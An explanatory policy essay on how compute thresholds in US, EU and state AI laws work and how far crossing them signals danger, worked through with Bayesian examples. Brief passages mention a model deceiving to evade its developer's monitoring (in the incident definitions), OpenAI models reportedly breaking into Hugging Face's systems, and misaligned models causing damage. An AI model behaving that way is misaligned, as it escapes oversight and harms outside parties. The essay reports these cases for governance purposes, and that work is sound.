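# Compute thresholds as signals of risk and intent when more actors can train advanced AI

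## Training compute and the rules that use it as a threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. Developers train a model by running very large numbers of arithmetic operations over text, images or other data. Since 2023, the United States government, the European Union and several American states have used the number of these operations to decide which developers must report to an authority or publish safety documents. Lawmakers like this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to provide for replacing both the number and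 the metric when the technology changes.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The unit is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures machine speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. A computing cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of top speed, so the same number of operations would take about a month.

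For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

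Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting 6 operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published. An outsider can check this using the hardware and training time. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on chips with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 4.4 × 10^25. The two estimates differ by about 15 per cent, which matters only for a model very close to a legal threshold.

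Larger errors come from putting the wrong number into the formula. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses only the active parameters and gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

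*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for which operations to count, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. They leave out test runs and later refinements. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data. California, New York and Illinois count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. These additions made little difference while pre-training took nearly all the computation. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so a published estimate of pre-training can now fall well short of the legal figure for the same model.

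### Reporting thresholds, caps, licences and limits on hardware

A threshold set as a number of training operations can trigger different kinds of rules. Under a reporting rule, a developer who crosses the threshold must inform an authority but may continue training. A cap forbids training beyond the threshold. A licence rule makes the developer wait for official permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which combines caps with licences. Chips would halt automatically at a set number of operations and would need a valid licence to run.

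Hardware limits apply to a machine regardless of what its owner computes with it. The American export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict sales of advanced chips to China according to the chips' performance. The rescinded American executive order on AI also set a hardware threshold, but only for reporting. It covered clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second.

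The kind of rule affects what an observer can infer when a developer crosses a compute threshold. Training past a cap breaks the law, which is itself evidence about the developer, while passing a reporting threshold is lawful and, for a large AI company, routine.

### The rules and their present status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the federal one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier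 AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt essentially the same template.

| Rule | Line, in operations | Trigger | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Training such a model, or planning to | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
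| The same order, biological models | 10^23 | Training mainly on biological sequences | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | General-purpose model above the line; the law presumes systemic risk | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Indicator that a model is general-purpose, if it can also produce language, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | In use |
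| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Training such a model; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, report at release, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Enacted in 2026; disclosure from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 (dates from the engrossed bill) |

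The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite its training compute, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses, but according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

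The state laws have two tiers. California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier developer as one who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that much. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. The requirements for a safety framework and risk summaries apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, because the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies. The definition counts only the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model appears to fall outside it unless its own computation exceeds 10^26 operations.

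New York ended up with nearly the same text after amending its original act. The version its legislature first passed also required more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

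No federal threshold has replaced the one in the revoked order. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as covering only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. It was still a bill at the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

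### What an authority learns, and when

The revoked executive order would have given officials the earliest notice. A company that intended to train a model above the threshold had to tell the government its plans before training began, and keep officials informed about its security measures, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends. It must include evidence that the model meets the condition. The Commission's AI Office can also demand the provider's technical documentation, which covers the computing resources used for training.

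American state officials will learn much less about compute. Under the amending bill of the New York State Senate (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the developer does not have to pass a safety test before filing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not have to give any model's training compute or the number of models above the threshold, although the responsible office can ask for more. The office will publish the names of those who have filed. Readers could infer that a listed company has trained or begun to train at least one model above 10^26 operations, and that it earns more than $500 million a year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires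 a statement with the same contents, renewed every year rather than every two years as in New York.

California's law has no such register. The developer must publish a report on a new model when it releases the model. The report must cover items such as languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it need not state compute. For models used only inside the company, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months.

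Models that a company uses only internally can still cause harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only inside OpenAI. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the EU's AI Act may cover a model they never release.

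The duties are more specific after a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring where that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states also require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The compute threshold helps determine which developers must report, but the information comes from the incident itself.

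Nearly all of these rules depend on developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical means in the European, American or British arrangements of checking a reported figure or detecting an unreported training run. Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, which would allow a rough check, but a developer with its own data centres has no such records. In New York, a company that fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a business of that size. The yearly audit in Illinois is a stronger check because auditors will see unredacted documents. However, it examines whether the company has complied with its safety and transparency duties, and the auditor is not required to report a recount of the training compute. California's legislature evidently saw the problem,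 as it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

### The lines against actual training runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The threshold of 10^26 in the order President Biden signed that October was therefore about five times the training compute of the best-known model of the day. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26. Less than two years after the order, the largest published estimate was five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one.

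Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. If that pace has held since Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use between 3.5 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 operations. This is an extrapolation, and leading developers seldom publish the figures needed to check it. The same article lists cost and chip supply among the reasons growth might slow. Even if the largest runs stop growing, more developers can reach a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

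Executive Order 14110 set a training compute threshold that almost no developer had yet reached. Several companies have now passed it, and many more models exceed the EU's lower threshold. What can an observer infer about a model's danger or its developer's intentions from the fact that the model exceeds a threshold, and can the observer infer less as more companies and states become able to train such models?

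## What it means for a threshold to be informative

A compute threshold is informative about danger if dangerous models exceed it more often than other models do. The size of this difference determines how much an observer should raise their estimate of the danger on learning that a developer has crossed the threshold. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The theorem is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

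posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the observer learns whether a developer has crossed the threshold, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio for a crossing is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of the cases the observer is looking for that cross the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases that cross it.

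likelihood ratio = hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate

If 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones cross the threshold, the ratio of the two rates is 4, and learning that a model has crossed multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by four. At a ratio of 1, dangerous and harmless models cross equally often, so an observer learns nothing from a crossing. The further the ratio is above 1, the more informative a crossing is.

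The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the share of cases that are of the kind sought. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, so two officials who disagree about how many models are dangerous can still agree on the ratio. Any remaining disagreement comes from their estimates of the base rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes a school of statisticians who measure evidence by likelihood ratios alone for this reason. One of them, Richard Royall, argued that the two rates in the ratio are better known and more objective than anyone's prior probabilities.

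His argument is only partly convincing for AI models, because calculating a hit rate requires a list of dangerous models and there is no agreed list. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* mentions the same difficulty in medicine, where a doctor who already knew which patients had the disease would not need the test. Doctors can at least calibrate a quick test against a slower and better one, but any estimate of a compute threshold's hit rate relies mostly on judgment.

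### Danger and intent

Both rates depend on what the observer is looking for. Crossing the threshold could be good evidence that a model is dangerous but poor evidence that its developer means harm.

The malaria paper describes a similar case. A doctor can use a blood test to find out whether a patient carries malaria parasites or whether malaria is causing the patient's fever. Where infection is common, many people with a fever from another illness also carry parasites, so the test is worse at identifying the cause of a fever, even though it detects parasites just as well. Suppose the test detects parasites perfectly and everyone ill with malaria has them. The likelihood ratio for malaria as the cause is then 10 if 10 per cent of the other feverish patients carry parasites, and 2 if half of them do.

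A regulator could likewise count training operations perfectly and still learn little about intent, if many developers with ordinary commercial aims cross the threshold. (This leaves aside developers who cross in order to be noticed.)

"Dangerous" also needs a definition. Bommasani and colleagues object that training compute does not reflect how a model is distributed and adopted in the economy. A threshold's hit rate will therefore depend on whether an observer wants to know what a model can do or how much harm it will cause in use.

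### One thousand developers

Suppose there are 1,000 developers with one model each, and 10 of the models are dangerous. The base rate is 1 per cent and the prior odds are 10 to 990. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how many real models exceed the legal thresholds.

At first, training above the threshold is expensive. Nine of the 10 dangerous models cross it, and so do 5 of the other 990. The hit rate is 90 per cent, the false-alarm rate is about 0.5 per cent, and the likelihood ratio is about 178. Multiplying the prior odds by 178 gives posterior odds of 9 to 5, so 9 of the 14 models above the threshold, or 64 per cent, are dangerous. Counting gives the same percentage, but the formula also separates the contribution of the threshold from that of the base rate.

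Then computing gets cheaper. The same 9 dangerous models are above the threshold, but 200 of the other 990 are now above it too. The false-alarm rate is now 20 per cent and the ratio has fallen to about 4.5. Only 9 of the 209 models above the threshold, or 4 per cent, are dangerous.

Finally, suppose that developers also learn to build dangerous models with less compute, so that only 5 of the 10 cross the threshold. The hit rate falls to 50 per cent and the ratio to about 2.5. Of the 205 models above the threshold, 2 per cent are dangerous.

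Most of the loss came from the rise in false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same pattern in software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If the software detects all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent matters much less. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 58 per cent of alarms are still genuine. The false-alarm rate matters more because, when the thing sought is rare, nearly every case is a possible false alarm. It can also change by a larger factor, since a detection rate of 50 per cent can at most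 double, whereas a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent could fall a hundredfold.

The same example gives different figures for intent. Suppose 2 of the 1,000 developers plan to attack someone with their models, and both cross the threshold. At the start, 2 of the 14 developers above the threshold, or 14 per cent, have such a plan, while 64 per cent of the models in that group are dangerous. Once 209 developers are above the threshold, the share with such a plan falls to 1 per cent.

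### A weak signal in a dangerous population

The percentage of models above the threshold that are dangerous can also rise while the likelihood ratio stays low. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 models are dangerous instead of 10, and that 90 of them cross the threshold, along with 200 of the other 900. The ratio is about 4, slightly lower than the 4.5 with 10 dangerous models. Yet 90 of the 290 models above the threshold are dangerous, or 31 per cent, compared with 4 per cent before. This increase is due entirely to the higher base rate.

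| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous among those above | Dangerous among those below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers can cross | 90% | 0.5% | 178 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 1 of 986 (0.1%) |
| Many can cross | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 9 of 209 (4%) | 1 of 791 (0.1%) |
| Many can cross, half the dangerous models stay below | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 5 of 205 (2%) | 5 of 795 (0.6%) |
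| Many can cross, dangerous models are ten times as common | 90% | 22% | 4.1 | 90 of 290 (31%) | 10 of 710 (1.4%) |

In real tests too, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the condition is. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* discusses software that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The software detects 79 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 20.5 per cent of people without the condition, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. In a study population where 8.4 per cent had the condition, 26 per cent of positive results were correct. With the same accuracy in a population where 1 per cent had it, about 4 per cent would be correct.

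Saying that the threshold has become less informative is therefore different from saying that developers above it are less worth watching. The first claim depends only on the likelihood ratio, while the second also depends on the base rate. Philosophers distinguish incremental evidence, which is the change in belief that a piece of news brings about, from total evidence, which is everything that bears on the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* illustrates the difference with a drug test that correctly identifies 95 per cent of heroin users and 90 per cent of non-users. If 3 per cent of the population use heroin, a random person who tests positive has a 23 per cent chance of being a user. The result has raised the probability more than sevenfold, but the person is still probably not a user. Mistaking a large increase for a high probability is the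 base-rate fallacy. An official could make the opposite mistake by seeing a ratio of only 4 and losing interest in a group where nearly a third of the models are dangerous.

The likelihood ratio can also change between populations. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes that the likelihood ratios of medical tests vary with the setting, earlier tests and the patients' age and sex. Cheaper training might raise both the false-alarm rate and the base rate among AI developers, so a ratio that was right when a legislature chose its threshold might be wrong a few years later.

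### When everyone crosses, or no one does

If all 1,000 developers cross the threshold, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100 per cent and their ratio is 1, so the observer learns nothing beyond the base rate. A register of everyone above the threshold might help an authority that had no list of developers, but it would not help the authority choose among them.

If no developer crosses the threshold, both rates are zero and the likelihood ratio of a crossing is undefined. The observer also learns nothing from seeing a developer stay below, because all of them do. The American threshold of October 2023 was close to this situation. It could still be useful, since an observer might have had good reason to expect danger from the first developers to cross. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this argument for thresholds above the largest existing models,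 on the grounds that models beyond that size may have dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict and that nobody has seen before. The argument is reasonable, but with no crossings to count, an observer has to assume the likelihood ratio rather than estimate it from data.

Between these extremes, moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical lie detector test of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research supports. With a sensitive setting, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. With a strict setting, only 2 spies and 39 loyal employees fail. The strict setting misses more spies, but failing it is much stronger evidence of being a spy, with a likelihood ratio of about 51, compared with about 5 for the sensitive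 setting.

The threshold with the highest likelihood ratio is not necessarily the best, because raising a threshold may make each crossing stronger evidence that a model is dangerous while letting more of the dangerous models fall below it. Heim and Koessler describe the same choice between a high threshold, which may miss risky models, and a low one, which burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

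### Cheap reports and costly restrictions

How probable a danger must be before an authority acts depends on the harm that acting or not acting could do. Medicine has a standard way of working this out, which Pauker and Kassirer developed in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* explains that, in their model, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. That point can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

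A simple version for regulators needs two quantities. Let C be the cost of applying a rule to one developer, and B the harm that the rule prevents if the developer's model is dangerous. The rule is worth applying when

probability of danger > C ÷ B

Suppose a report imposes a burden of 1 unit, including the time officials spend reading it, and prevents 50 units of harm on average when the model is dangerous. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent. If a restriction on the model imposes a burden of 40 units and prevents 100 units of harm in such cases, it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40 per cent.

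When few developers can cross the threshold and 64 per cent of the models above it are dangerous, requiring reports and restricting developers both prevent more harm than they cost. When many developers can cross it and 4 per cent of the models above it are dangerous, only reporting does. Reports from 209 developers cost 209 units and prevent 450 units of harm, while restricting the same developers would cost 8,360 units and prevent 900. If half the dangerous models stay below the threshold, reporting is barely worthwhile, costing 205 units and preventing 250 units of harm. Even where 31 per cent of the models above the threshold are dangerous, restricting them all would cost more than the harm it prevented.

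Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They argue that regulators should attach duties that are less costly and easier to reverse to cruder measures, and keep costly duties for measures that track risk more closely. Training compute would be a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields also use such filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and thoroughly assesses ecological risk only if it does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but accepts it as a first filter.

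A filter needs to be followed by a good second test. The National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for action against an employee. It added that doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have a more accurate follow-up test, but that no such test exists for the polygraph.

In the example of the thousand developers, suppose officials examine the 209 models above the threshold with a second test that detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It flags about 8 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 45 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify the restriction. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* shows that a test with a higher likelihood ratio needs fewer repetitions to reach a given level of confidence. This calculation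 assumes that each test's errors are independent of the others'. Counting a model's training operations a second time would add almost nothing, because it would mostly repeat the errors of the first count.

Even if a report places little burden on developers, it may not be worth requiring if nobody acts on it. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to investigate each one. Officials who receive 209 reports, 200 of them about harmless models, might do the same. The benefit of reporting would then fall towards zero, while the burden on developers would remain.

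The signal's usefulness also depends on whether it changes what the authority does. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to affect how the doctor manages the patient. If 10 per cent of all models are dangerous and reporting is worthwhile above 2 per cent, an authority that knows nothing about developers' compute should want reports from all of them. The threshold is then useful mainly for excusing the 710 developers below it, of whom 1.4 per cent have dangerous models. Excusing them saves 710 units in reports and gives up 500 units of prevented harm.

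Researchers disagree about compute thresholds partly because they have different uses in mind. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside closer proxies. Someone who believes the likelihood ratio is low could consistently support a duty to report at a given number of operations but oppose a cap at the same number. The paper also notes that regulators can measure compute reliably, whereas data on how people use a model after its release may track risk better but are hard to collect.

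### What an observer learns from a developer below the threshold

Staying below a threshold is evidence too, with a likelihood ratio of its own. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives the formula for a negative medical test, which in the terms used here is

(1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

A ratio near zero is very reassuring, and a ratio of 1 is again uninformative. When few developers can cross the threshold, the ratio is about 0.1. An observer who learns that a developer has stayed below the threshold should then divide the odds of danger by about ten, which lowers a probability of 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

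When cheaper computing lets 200 harmless models cross, a crossing becomes far weaker evidence of danger, but this ratio rises only to 0.13, so staying below is almost as reassuring as before. More efficient training mainly weakens that reassurance, because dangerous models then need less compute. If half of them stay below, the ratio is 0.63 and the probability of danger below the threshold is 0.6 per cent, not much less than the 1 per cent for all developers.

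A low percentage of dangerous models below the threshold can be misleading. With the polygraph on its strict setting, 99.9 per cent of those who pass are loyal, but so are 99.9 per cent of all the employees, so passing is little evidence of loyalty. The National Research Council worried that agencies would trust such results and relax their other security checks. An AI regulator who read only the reports from developers above a threshold would run the same risk, because the regulator would never hear about the dangerous models below it, even if they were half the total.

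The absence of a report is even weaker evidence, because a developer may have crossed the threshold without reporting it. Suppose 9 of the 10 dangerous models are above the threshold but 3 of their developers conceal the fact. The threshold has a hit rate of 90 per cent, but the hit rate of the reports is only 60 per cent. The regulator has no report for four dangerous models, only one of which is below the threshold.

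## What compute and measured capability say about risk

Nobody has a list of dangerous models from which to count hits and false alarms, so the case for compute thresholds rests on an argument about what more computation does to a model. Heim and Koessler set it out most fully, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, follows nearly the same steps:

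1. Developers who spend more compute on training get more generally capable models.
2. More capable models can cause harm on a larger scale.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards.
4. No other measure has all these properties.
5. Regulators should therefore use training compute as a first filter, to choose which models to examine more closely.

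Critics have attacked each of these claims, and some objections that looked minor in 2024 have become more serious since.

### From compute to capability

Scaling laws are one source of evidence that more compute makes models more capable. Researchers found these laws by training models of different sizes and measuring each one's loss, which is its error when predicting text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, provided that developers increase model size and data in proportion. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, but this relationship is much less consistent. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although Heim and Koessler note that some of these results reversed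 at still larger sizes.

The best-known criticism of this step is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that trains language models. She points out that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She attributes the gains to cleaner data, better training methods and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

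Most of this evidence, however, concerns the number of parameters, whereas a threshold counts operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 7 × 10^23 operations. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon is 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Hooker's other main example is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that performs worse than one with 8 billion. BLOOM was trained on only 366 billion tokens, so despite its size it used about 4 × 10^23 operations, roughly half as many as Llama-3 8B. The Falcon example still holds when measured in compute, because Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the operations, within eight months of Falcon's release.

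Heim and Koessler answer that a developer using a given method cannot reduce compute without getting a weaker model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability over time, which is a reason to revise the threshold.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where the threshold should be set. Scaling laws reliably predict a model's loss but not its capabilities. Many of these laws are based on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training an entire model. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have improved erratically. None of the rules she examined gives a reason for setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26.

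Heim and Koessler see the same unpredictability as a reason to examine the largest models. The dispute is partly about what a compute threshold means. Hooker's evidence is a strong objection to the claim that danger begins at 10^26 operations, but a much weaker one to a threshold that only identifies the largest current models, since lawmakers can find those without predicting anything.

### Reasoning training

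Pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The model typically attempts many problems with checkable answers and receives a reward for the correct ones.

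Epoch compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Epoch thinks the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little. These are informed guesses, because OpenAI has not published the figures. The gains also can't be attributed to training alone, because o1-high uses more computation on each answer.

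Better figures exist for R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The model scored 10 per cent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. Epoch estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the total was roughly 4 × 10^24. A compute threshold would separate the weaker version from the stronger one only if it fell in the narrow gap between those two figures.

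The EU and the American states already count reinforcement learning, which answers part of the objection. But their rules give every operation equal weight, even if an operation in reasoning training adds far more capability than one in pre-training. Heim and Koessler advised in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training. They observed that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. R1-Zero made that advice outdated within a year. In 2025 Epoch found that developers were increasing reasoning compute tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. That growth has to slow once reasoning training uses most of a developer's chips.

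Heim and Koessler's better reply is that if all developers adopt the same improvements, every model gains, and those with the most pre-training should stay ahead. Some improvements even work better on larger models. A model at the 10^26 threshold would then be more capable than lawmakers expected in 2023, but the models above the threshold would still be the most capable. This reply depends on developers dividing their compute between pre-training and reasoning training in similar proportions, and OpenAI's recent models are evidence that they do not always do so.

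### Computation spent when people use a model

A user can also get more out of a finished model by spending more computation on running it, which specialists call inference. The user can let the model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. For repeated attempts the gain is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

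probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a more than 99 per cent chance in 100, with no change in its training compute. The user must still recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program has broken into a computer but hard when a biological procedure takes months of laboratory work to test. Repeated attempts should therefore weaken compute thresholds as a signal of danger more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

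None of the main thresholds counts inference, the computation used to run a model, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European, American and British arrangements don't address it. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more computation when running the model. That factor of 100 is illustrative, not measured. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training are worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. These estimates date from 2023, before reasoning models existed, so the figure could have risen since.

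The software around a model also affects what it can do. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic connects its Claude models to programming tools and databases. The tools make the models far better at programming without further training. Hooker adds that a user can paste sensitive biological data into a model that accepts long enough inputs, or connect the model to a search engine, with almost no additional training compute.

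Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article defending the thresholds, replies that lawmakers could also count the computation used for reinforcement learning or inference. Reinforcement learning is straightforward to add, but inference is not, because nobody knows before a model's release how much computation its use will require. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that developers rarely publish the data needed to estimate this even for a single answer. A total across all users would mainly measure popularity, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users performs an enormous number of operations on harmless questions.

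It helps regulators that users pay for inference on every task, often buying it from a cloud company that keeps records. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. First, people can misuse them for more harmful purposes, and a model with its own misaligned aims could do more damage. Second, people will use them more widely and depend on them more, so a failure will affect more of society. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, which weakens the second reason, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

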